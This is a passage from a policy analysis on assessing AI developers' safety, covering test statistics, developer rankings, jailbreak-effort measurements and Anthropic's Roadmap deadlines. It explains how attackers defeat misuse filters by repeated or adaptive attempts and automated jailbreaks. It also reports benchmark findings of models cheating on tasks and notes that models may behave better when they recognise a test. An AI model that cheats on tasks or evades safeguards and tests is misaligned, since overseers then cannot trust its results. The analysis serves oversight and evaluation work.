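| 70% | 15% | Less than 0.01% |
| 80% | 38% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 95% | 91% | 23% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 75% |

The longer test almost never passes a bad defence, but it also fails a 95%-reliable one about three times out of four. An assessor has to decide which mistake is worse. For the theft of weights, which nobody can undo, it makes sense to accept failing more good defences. For a minor fault that staff can correct the next day, the ten-run test may be adequate. But if a defence passes that test with one failure, the assessor can be 95% confident only that it stops at least 61% of attacks, not 90%.

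Retakes weaken either test. If a developer with a 70%-reliable defence can take the ten-run test three times without improving anything, its chance of passing at least once rises from 15% to 38%. The assessor should therefore publish every attempt, and the developer should have to show what it repaired before trying again.

Exercises that involve staff can't provide this much evidence. At one unannounced exercise a week, 29 simulated weight thefts like Fernhill's would take more than six months, and the staff would soon expect them. Four successes out of four show only that reliability is at least 47%, at 95% confidence. The assessor would do better to report "four out of four" than a percentage, and to support that result with inspections and automated tests of the alarms.

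### Why repeated runs can count as one

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, meaning that one result doesn't make the same result more likely in the next run. Runs against a single defence often aren't independent. Suppose a misuse filter always stops nine of the ten methods that attackers use and never stops the tenth. If an attacker picks a method at random, the filter is 90% reliable.

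An assessor who picks one method at random and repeats it 29 times has a 90% chance of seeing 29 successes, compared with only 5% for an assessor who tests the same filter but picks a method at random for each of 29 runs. Repeating one method 29 times therefore provides about as much evidence as running it once.

Repeated exercises can also give similar results because the same staff are on shift. If the best analyst works every Tuesday night, ten exercises on Tuesday nights mostly test that analyst. People also remember the previous exercise and stay alert for a while, and a faulty alarm will fail every time until somebody repairs it. Assessors should therefore vary the method, the shift and the attacking team, and leave enough time between exercises for staff to return to normal. They should report the number of distinct methods and shifts as well as the number of runs.

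Varying the attacks in a test doesn't account for an attacker who learns. In the filter example, someone who tries each method once will find the unblocked one within ten attempts and can then use it every time. The same filter that stopped 90% of random attacks will then stop none of this attacker's. A percentage from past tests measures the defence only against the attacks in those tests, and an attacker has an incentive to try others.

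Even an attacker who never learns can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. One person can make seven attempts against a misuse filter in a few minutes. A thief who needs a new stolen account for each attempt will find this harder, so whoever sets the gate should also consider what the attacker loses with each failed attempt.

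For these reasons, a gate should combine repeated tests of known methods with a test in which the attackers can adapt. The pass condition might read:

The assessor will choose 29 attack methods at random from a list the developer has not seen, and the defence must stop all of them. A team of six testers will then have four weeks to get past the same defence, and may study each failure before trying again. The developer passes only if this team also fails. The assessor will publish the number of attempts, the hours the team spent and the results of any earlier tests for this gate.

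The random sample supports a claim about the methods on the list. The four-week test doesn't produce a meaningful percentage, but it gives outsiders an idea of how much work an attacker as skilled as the test team would need to do. A developer whose defences are broken in the last week has still failed, but it is in a much better position than one whose defences are broken on the first afternoon. Publishing the hours the team took shows that difference while still recording the result as a failure.

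### How long a pass should last

Established schemes let a pass last for years. CMMC and the ECB's bank tests both run on a three-year cycle, and rescue teams repeat INSARAG's process every five years. These intervals suit organisations that change slowly, but would be too long for most AI gates, given Brundage and colleagues' estimate that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

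How long a pass remains valid should depend on the practice. Locks, walls and isolated networks change slowly, so a pass based on inspecting them could last two or three years. A pass for incident response should probably last no more than a year, because staff leave and forget their training. For filters against misuse, three months would be a reasonable limit, since new ways around them appear constantly and retesting takes little effort. These figures are judgements, and an assessor should shorten them if repeated tests keep finding new faults.

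CMMC also requires suppliers to affirm every year that they still comply, or their status lapses. This costs little and makes a senior manager ask whether anything has changed. The aerospace settlement suggests that an affirmation is more valuable if a false one can lead to a penalty, but it can't replace a new test.

Some changes should cancel a pass before it expires. The assessor usually needs to repeat only the tests that the change affects:

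| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A much more capable model | Tests of theft and misuse, with stronger attackers |
| A new tool or wider permissions for an existing model | Tests of any safeguard the model could now get around |
| A new alarm system, filter or network layout | Known attacks, followed by a short test with attackers who can adapt |
| A new data centre, cloud supplier or contractor with access | The inventory of copies and access routes |
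| The loss of many of the people who respond to incidents | An unannounced exercise on the affected shifts |
| A real breach, or the discovery of a new attack method | Every test whose result it calls into question |

The standard behind a pass can also go out of date. CMMC still uses the second revision of its list of security requirements, although the US standards agency published a third in May 2024. Officials told GAO that updating the training and exams alone could take up to a year. INSARAG reviews its checklists annually. The standard for an AI gate needs review at least that often, with a published reason for each change. Developers that have already passed could keep their status until it expires, unless the change addresses an attack already in use.

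The developer should have to report any change listed in the table within a few days. The assessor should decide which tests to repeat, because a developer with a release coming up has a strong incentive to call every change minor. For routine software updates, which would otherwise cancel passes every week, the assessor could rerun the recorded attacks automatically and step in only if one succeeds.

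## Whether one set of gates can compare AI developers

Two developers can both pass a gate against misuse even though one developer's model is much easier to misuse, because each developer chooses its own test, pass mark and judge. A shared gate would remove those differences. Researchers already compare developers in several ways, and their results suggest which safety practices a shared gate could measure.

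### Scores for written frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison by scoring the published frameworks of twelve developers. Their 65 criteria fall into four groups: how a developer identifies risks, how it analyses them, what protections it applies, and who is responsible for decisions. Each group counts for a quarter of the total score. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to criteria they considered more important.

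Each criterion has a checklist of what a framework should contain. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for partial coverage, and 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% as the coverage improves. Phrases such as "we may consider" lower the score. On some criteria, a developer can earn full marks in either of two ways, such as testing its models thoroughly itself or having outsiders do so. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored the fourth, and two more then checked all 780 scores. They published quotations and reasons for the scores, so a developer that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

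Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, from Abu Dhabi, was third with 24%, and the Canadian company Cohere was last with 8%. The order depends partly on weighting the four groups equally. Without the group on responsibility, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, and G42 would fall to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. G42's position also warrants caution because SaferAI, which ran the study, helped write the company's framework, as the researchers disclose.

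Nearly every developer scored zero for a process to discover unidentified kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. Developers could fix the last two gaps fairly quickly, since other industries have had auditors and risk officers for decades. A framework that combined every developer's best provisions on responsibility would score 75% in that group, against a median of 20%. In the study's revised text, a framework that combined the best provisions from all four groups would score 54% overall.

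METR's survey covers the same twelve developers but lists what their policies contain instead of scoring them. All twelve describe protections for models in use, some form of accountability, and how the developer will update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, with the South Korean company Naver as the exception. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. The threats that appear most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

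These counts are useful for writing a shared gate. A gate on weight theft, for example, would require developers to demonstrate something that eleven of the twelve already say they do. But a vague paragraph counts as much as a precise one, and policies with different purposes can be counted together. Cohere's policy counts as covering weight security, although the threats listed in it are malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination rather than catastrophes. METR warns that some policies differ substantially, and it doesn't rank them.

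### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on much more than their frameworks. The Summer 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights, so each reviewer decided which indicators mattered most within a domain. It averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

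| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
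| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and it was the weakest domain overall.

The institute publishes the index twice a year and keeps most of the indicators the same so that readers can follow each company's progress. Since the winter edition, Meta's overall grade has risen, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. Small changes like these are weak evidence that a company's practices have changed. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below a C+, so a few slightly higher grades would have kept it at a C+. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and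 military use, which could have changed a company's grade even if its practices stayed the same.

### Whether the rankings reward candour

All three comparisons depend largely on what developers choose to disclose. A developer that secures its model weights well but writes a terse policy can rank below one with poor security and a well-written policy. The scores for Google DeepMind and Meta show how much the choice of documents matters. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead, because its framework describes threats in more detail and Google's relies more on discretionary phrases. The index and another tracker, AI Lab Watch, both put Google well ahead, and both also count such things as published safety research. AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

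Four of the index's nine indicators for current harms are outside measurements, taken from safety benchmarks. But another of its 37 indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned their best grade for information sharing. The top four companies would rank in the same order without that domain, so their lead doesn't come from it alone, although their openness also gives reviewers more to credit in the other domains.

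xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and all four scored below 1. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began its surveys, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers also criticised gaps in its testing for dangerous abilities, so the lower grade may well be deserved, but outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from not answering the survey.

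Stelling and colleagues accept that a developer's practice may be better or worse than its framework. They reply that their criteria cover practices a developer ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They ignored other documents because SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, used everything a developer had published, which could favour large companies that publish more.

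The Future of Life Institute says it chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. It calls its inability to verify their claims a significant limitation, and says it can't assess how well they protect their weights because they rarely disclose this. Both replies are reasonable for studies of public accountability, because a company that explains nothing is harder to hold to account, whatever its staff do in private. But a gate on weight theft needs evidence that neither study could collect.

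Both rankings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, so the rankings' agreement on frameworks is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

### Repeated attacks by one outside body

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests several leading developers' safeguards by trying to defeat them. It records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests it should refuse. This measures the safeguards a developer has actually put in place, regardless of what it has promised in its documents.

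The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the time experts needed to jailbreak the model rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The experts still found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The institute's list of publications showed no newer figures for this trend by late October 2026, and both models are now old.

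The increase is good evidence that some developers have made misuse harder. The institute attributes the progress to extra layers of protection, such as separate systems that monitor conversations as they happen. But it doesn't name the two models or say whether the same developer made both. It also found that basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent models, while others withstood specialists for many hours. Two models released in the same month could therefore differ about as much as the two in the trend, and the 40-fold increase can't be used as a rate of progress for the whole industry.

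Protection also varies within a single model. Developers have concentrated on biological misuse, and Davies, a researcher at the institute, puts protection at 5 hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. A developer could therefore pass a demanding gate on biology and still have weak protection elsewhere.

In data from a public competition, differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. This is the most encouraging result for anyone designing a gate, because a gate is supposed to describe the developer rather than the model. The institute concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into them. Time to a jailbreak therefore comes closer to describing the developer than most tests of AI do.

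The institute says its report is not meant to compare developers, so customers can't use it to choose between them. FAR.AI has published results by name. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported what it would cost an attacker to defeat the safeguards of four models reliably, under identical conditions. The results differed by a factor of more than a hundred. They can be set beside the two rankings based mostly on documents:

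| Developer | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute grade | Estimated cost of defeating one model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | No success below $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | No success below $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 16% | F | Under $300, and $24 in its weakest area (Grok 4.5) |

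The developers with the best frameworks also had the strongest safeguards, so the documents may be more informative than critics fear. But the index gives Google and OpenAI the same letter grade, and the same C+ for risk assessment, even though Google's model cost an attacker far less to defeat. The comparison covers only four developers and one model from each, so it can't establish how well documents predict practice in general.

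### Obstacles to a common scale

Even for safeguards against misuse, developers have no agreed way to judge whether the safeguards work or how they compare across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI.

Comparing developers is difficult partly because they offer different products. Some release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A gate on weight theft would be pointless for these models, and an assessor should mark it "not applicable" rather than "passed". A gate on misuse still makes sense, but open-weight models will usually do badly on it because users can remove their safeguards. Davies reports that these models are about 15 times easier to compromise. The poor result on this gate is fair, since criminals can download the models too.

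Models also differ in how much harm they could do. An unprotected model that is weak in biology may be less dangerous than a well-protected one that could guide a novice through an experiment. The UK institute's measure records whether a model complies with a request, but not whether its answer is accurate. Assessors should therefore compare safeguards only between models that have crossed the same danger threshold.

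It can also be unclear which model should represent a developer. The safety company Gray Swan has launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was among the worst at completing tasks honestly, cheating in 62.8% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, at 0.8%. Google could look like the best developer or one of the worst, depending on the model and the benchmark.

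Unequal access and redactions also distort comparisons. Assessors can find more faults at a developer that lets them read its incident records than at one that offers only the public model, so the more open developer may look worse if it is audited at AAL-2 and the other at AAL-1. Assessors should compare developers only on tests they could run at all of them, and publish any additional findings separately. They also need the right to publish the results of the shared tests in full, because if each developer could redact its worst figure, the remaining figures would be of little use in judging which developer is safer.

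Some developers will refuse to take part. Stelling and colleagues scored only companies that had published a framework. Six others, including Mistral, avoided a score because they had not published the frameworks they promised after the Seoul summit, while Cohere published one and came last. The index avoids this problem by grading companies on whatever evidence is available, but a reader who sees an F can't tell whether the company failed or stayed silent. A shared gate should record "declined" as a separate result. Customers and regulators should treat it no better than a failure, since otherwise a developer that expects to fail will decline.

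Finally, attackers improve. In February 2026, the UK institute announced an automated technique for defeating the best-defended systems, so tests before and after that date may not be comparable. Testers can correct for this by retesting an older model with the new tools. Suppose they need eight hours to defeat model A in January and, with better tools, four hours to defeat the newer model B in July. If they retest model A in July and defeat it in one hour, then B takes four times as long to defeat as A with the same tools, although the first two results alone would suggest that protection had halved. This correction would require developers to keep an older model, with its original safeguards, available to testers.

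### Three measures that could be compared fairly

The following set of measures is the author's inference from the evidence, and no scheme described above uses it. The aim is to cover both misuse and theft with as few measures as possible. An outsider can count the results of each measure, and a developer can't improve those results by rewriting a policy.

| Measure | Result to publish | When it doesn't apply |
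|---|---|---|
| Effort needed to defeat misuse safeguards | Expert hours and cost for biological and cyber misuse, with an older model as a reference | The model is below the danger threshold |
| Response to a simulated theft of weights | Number of attempts stopped, and the largest share of the dummy file that got out | The developer has released the weights |
| Time to repair a serious fault | Days until the assessor confirms the repair, including the slowest case | The assessor found no serious fault |

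For the first measure, one team should test every developer's most capable public model in the same month. Outsiders can buy access to these models, so developers would struggle to avoid the test, although they could ban the testers' accounts. The team should report each kind of misuse separately because protection varies so much between them.

The theft exercise could follow the Fernhill example and would need the developer's consent. The share of the file that gets out is a fairer measure than staff response time, because developers' networks differ in speed.

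Repair times matter because no developer's safeguards have withstood every attack. The assessor should count from the day it reports the fault until it has repeated the attack without success. If an open-weight model has a fault, the developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, and the assessor should say so. Developers also need a shared definition of "serious", or each will call its own faults minor. The Frontier Model Forum has begun work on one for cybersecurity and, according to Business Standard's *Explained*, has released the first version of a common method for measuring how severe a jailbreak is.

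Developers can all take the same tests, but the pass mark can vary with the harm each model could enable. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break might be adequate for a model that offers little more than a textbook, but not for one that could help a novice make a weapon. The assessor should therefore publish the measurements as well as whether each developer passed. It shouldn't average the three measures, because a good average can hide a serious weakness. Repeating the tests every few months would show whether each developer was improving, at least against the attacks the testers knew.

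These measures leave out most of what the index tries to judge, such as whether managers would delay a profitable release or whether employees feel safe reporting a problem. Expert reviewers can form a view on those questions, but a shared gate would make their judgements look more precise than they are. The measures also do not cover alignment. Benchmarks such as Gray Swan's may eventually help, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use.

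A single body would need to run all three tests, and the UK institute is an obvious candidate because it already works with leading developers. But it would have to start naming them. Developers give it access voluntarily, and one that expected a bad result might withdraw. A law requiring large developers to take part would remove that risk. Without such a law, the institute could ask all the developers to agree to publication before any of them had seen a result.

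## Safety deadlines in AI and what became of them

Shared tests would show how well a developer's safeguards work in a given month, but not whether the developer improves them on schedule. To judge that, outsiders need dated promises and a record of what happened to them. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has the fullest record, because the company keeps its old goals online. The promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024 and the European Union's timetable for its AI law are useful comparisons.

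An organisation that promises to do something by a set date can fall short in three ways. It may deliver late, weaken the goal, or withdraw the goal without having met it.

### Why Anthropic gave up its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* implied that the company would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 24 February, doesn't include that commitment.

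Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The old commitment was also less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the commitment was binding.

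In place of the pause, Anthropic promised the Roadmap and a Risk Report every three to six months. The Roadmap's goals are meant to be ambitious but achievable. Anthropic hopes that publishing them will get departments to cooperate on safety work that competes with commercial priorities. It thinks the old policy led departments to cooperate in this way on the company's current protections.

Anthropic still promises to delay under two conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it can match those measures. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has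 worse safety.

### How critics and defenders judged the exchange

Mowshowitz considers a gate before release the most important thing lost. Anthropic offers to make strong arguments that its models are safe, but it decides for itself whether they are strong. He also worries that a company with no commitment to pause won't stay practically able to pause.

Williams and Freund began with a similar view. They write that a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to act, whereas a report that admits high risk but defends going ahead would not. They became more positive because they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep. They still think Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval for its most capable models.

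The argument resumed in October 2026, when the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety. For example, it had Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

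Better evidence for his side came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He added that the company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety work.

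Anthropic has delayed a model without having committed to do so, which weakens the claim that only a hard commitment could make it wait. But the news coverage includes no pass condition for January and no outsider who will judge the progress, so if training starts on time, the public will know only that Anthropic was satisfied.

Version 3.0 of the policy gave outsiders more to check, but it weakened the consequences for Anthropic of falling short. Under the old policy, the consequence was severe but depended on Anthropic declaring a threshold, which the company had reason not to do. The Roadmap's goals have dates and fairly specific contents, but nothing happens to a release or training run if Anthropic misses one.

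### The Roadmap's goals up to December 2026

The table lists every goal that Anthropic has published on the Roadmap, including those it has since moved to its archive.

| Goal | Original date | Revised date | Outcome | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Declared met on 2 April, with two projects | Anthropic |
| Write an internal report on data retention and misuse | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March | Anthropic |
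| Complete the first phase of a secure research prototype | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" | Anthropic |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met on 8 July | Anthropic |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | None | Declared met | Anthropic |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | None | Retired on 19 October | Anthropic |
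| Find ways around safeguards at least as well as paid outsiders | 1 January 2027 | None | Declared met as of 6 October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Anthropic |
| Move towards recording and analysing all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Anthropic |
| Make a "strong majority" of listed security improvements | 1 July 2027 | None | Open, with two areas added in October | Anthropic |
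| Publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | Anthropic |
| Publish a proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | Anthropic |

Anthropic set the last two goals in October. As of 24 November, it had added nothing to its list of updates since 19 October. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation on both subjects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, so at least some of the work had been done. He also wrote that embedded evaluators had begun working at the company.

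Anthropic has closed seven goals and considers six of them met, but three of those six required only a report, a set of proposals or a choice of projects, not a safety practice that worked. The goal on the pace of development is also nearly impossible to miss, because explaining why a proposal wasn't published would satisfy it. Most of the demanding goals fall due in 2027, and the early results are weak evidence of whether Anthropic will meet them.

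Anthropic's Risk Reports show how self-assessment can go wrong even when a company is trying to be candid. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

The February report also rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic later discovered that its bioweapon filters had been off in 133 million chats with contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating for February to "low" and warned that similar problems were now more likely to exist. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the rating in public, but the original assessors had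 never considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and a second team might have asked about them.

### The security prototype

One of the two security projects was a small model of how Anthropic's research would work under extreme security. The plan included isolated networks, limited remote connections and physical controls. In the first phase, staff only had to list the components they would need and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. They would then decide on next steps within two weeks.

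Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months. It said it wanted the staff to work on its wider list of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. These are sensible reasons, and the company gave them before the date passed, but outsiders had no way to check whether the other work improved safety enough to make up for the delay.

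In October, Anthropic announced that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. Staff had made an inventory of controls and begun putting them into use. They had also gone beyond the first phase's requirements by building prototype environments and running work in them to measure the lost productivity. But they had not focused on matching physical controls, "in favor of other work". The announcement mentions a study of the systems that would take longest to change, but no completed analysis of costs and timelines, which was half of what the first phase was supposed to produce.

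An outside judge would have needed the inventory, the analysis, a visit to the prototype, and a rule, agreed in April, on whether the inventory had to cover locks, guards and buildings. If it did have to cover them, a conditional pass would have suited this result. Anthropic could have moved on to the next phase but been required to finish the physical part by a fixed date. No such date exists, so the missing work may be forgotten.

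The delay may have done little harm. Mathur reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Such clusters are closer to real protection than an inventory is, whether or not the prototype led to them.

### The Constitution goal

Claude's Constitution is a document in which Anthropic sets out the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. The company promised to make its checks on whether training follows the document more complete by 1 October 2026. The goal had several parts, and Anthropic reported on them when it retired the goal on 19 October:

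| Part of the goal | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done |
| Check a representative sample of training data for conflicts with it | Done at first, then stopped as a routine because it found nothing that other reviews had missed |
| Use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, when assessing alignment | Done |
| Thoroughly test the company's arguments that its models are aligned | Done, but less extensively than intended |

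The last part matters most because it tests whether the rest can be trusted. One method is to deliberately train a model to misbehave, then check whether the usual assessment detects it. If it doesn't, a clean result for an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model behaves well. When Anthropic set the goal in February, it wrote that it had run several limited exercises of this kind and would need more to call the testing thorough. It later reported doing fewer than it had planned.

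Stopping the data check is easier to defend, since staff shouldn't spend time on a process that adds nothing. But a check that finds nothing could mean that the data is clean or that the check is poor. A judge could find out which by hiding known conflicts in the sample, as Fernhill's assessor did with dummy files. If the check found all 20 of 20 planted examples, the judge could be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of similar ones. Anthropic would then have good reason to drop the check.

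For the alignment tests, the judge would have needed an agreement, made in February, on the minimum number of deliberately flawed models. Outsiders should build some of these models and keep the flaws secret, because staff who know a model's flaws also know where to look for them.

Outside reviewers examined Anthropic's alignment arguments, but with much less access than this. METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the day after Anthropic retired the goal. The three reviewers relied solely on the company's internal report, so they could assess its reasoning but not rerun its tests, and they call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

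Anthropic had already made a smaller change in July. It had originally promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. After the change, the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but training can take months, so the public might wait considerably longer. The 90-day rule is the only part of the goal that Anthropic has promised to keep.

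### The red-teaming goal

This goal required an internal method of finding jailbreaks that at least matched the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. The method had to work against the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic would write a report comparing the method's findings with those from the bounty.

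Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of filters, for a total of 24 pairs. The system matched the best human attempt in one pair and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic dated the success to 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule.

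The 24 results are not 24 independent tests, because the same questions recur and successive filters probably share weaknesses. But even if only the eight questions counted as separate tests, a system no better than the best human would have only a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight by luck. The more serious doubts concern what Anthropic compared and how it scored the results.

The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the announced comparison covers only the biological filters. Anthropic also hasn't published how it decided that one jailbreak beat another, or whether the system's builders had seen the human attempts first. A system trained on the winning entries would have an unfair advantage. The best attempt on each question may not show everything the participants could do together, since they may have found a wider range of methods. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account,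 which could settle some of this.

This goal would have been the easiest of the three for an outsider to judge. The outsider could have fixed the scoring rule in advance and chosen new questions, including some on chemical weapons. People and the automated system would then have attacked the same filters, and graders would have scored the results without knowing which came from the system. The human attacks would have taken weeks, as bounties do, and the automated ones only days.

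The result is probably real and useful, because Anthropic can now look for weaknesses much faster, but it doesn't show that the filters are strong. The machine outdid the best human attacker within two days, and criminals might build something similar.

### The Seoul promises

The sixteen companies that signed up in Seoul in May 2024, some of which, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published frameworks by then, promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The frameworks were to state what level of risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

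| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by the summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published only a draft by the summit | xAI |
| Still had no framework when Stelling and colleagues scored the others in 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

Nine of the sixteen were therefore on time. Several published in the last week or so before the deadline, which suggests it influenced them. It had much less effect on the last six, who faced no penalty and had no one named to judge whether they had complied.

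xAI shows how a company can meet a deadline in form only. It published a draft on the first day of the summit, but the draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development. The company planned to release an updated version within three months, which would have been by 10 May. That date passed without one. The final framework appeared on 20 August, more than three months late and without the danger thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded.

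A judge could have refused to count the draft in February, because it covered no current model and so couldn't restrain one. The judge could also have compared the two versions in August and asked why xAI had removed the thresholds. Instead, outside researchers did this work afterwards, and xAI didn't need their approval.

The outcome of the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks remain intolerable is less clear. Anthropic lists the Seoul commitments among its voluntary commitments, which is hard to reconcile with its refusal in version 3.0 to promise to pause unilaterally. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to implement the safeguards it still promises unconditionally.

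### The European Union's own deadlines

Governments can write deadlines into law, but they also miss them. The EU's AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code of practice on general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the act. The final version came out on 10 July, 69 days late.

The duties that the code explains still began on 2 August, so the delay cut the time developers had to prepare with the code in hand from 92 days to 23. The European Commission could not enforce the duties until a year later, which softened the effect.

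Technical standards fell further behind schedule. They turn the act's general requirements into steps a company can follow, for example to manage risk or keep records. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by the end of April 2025, but the bodies later expected the work to run into 2026.

Companies then argued that they couldn't prepare for the act's rules on high-risk AI without the standards. The Commission agreed, and proposed a postponement in November 2025. The amending law took effect in late July 2026, only days before the first of these duties would have applied:

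| High-risk duties | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified uses, such as choosing job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into products that other safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

These duties apply to uses of AI rather than to frontier developers as such, but anyone writing a staged roadmap can learn from the delay. The duties depended on standards that a different organisation had to write, and when the standards were late, the duties were postponed too. A roadmap should identify such dependencies at the start and give each one its own date and owner. Otherwise, nobody may notice that one is late until the main deadline is close, when postponing that deadline is the easiest option.

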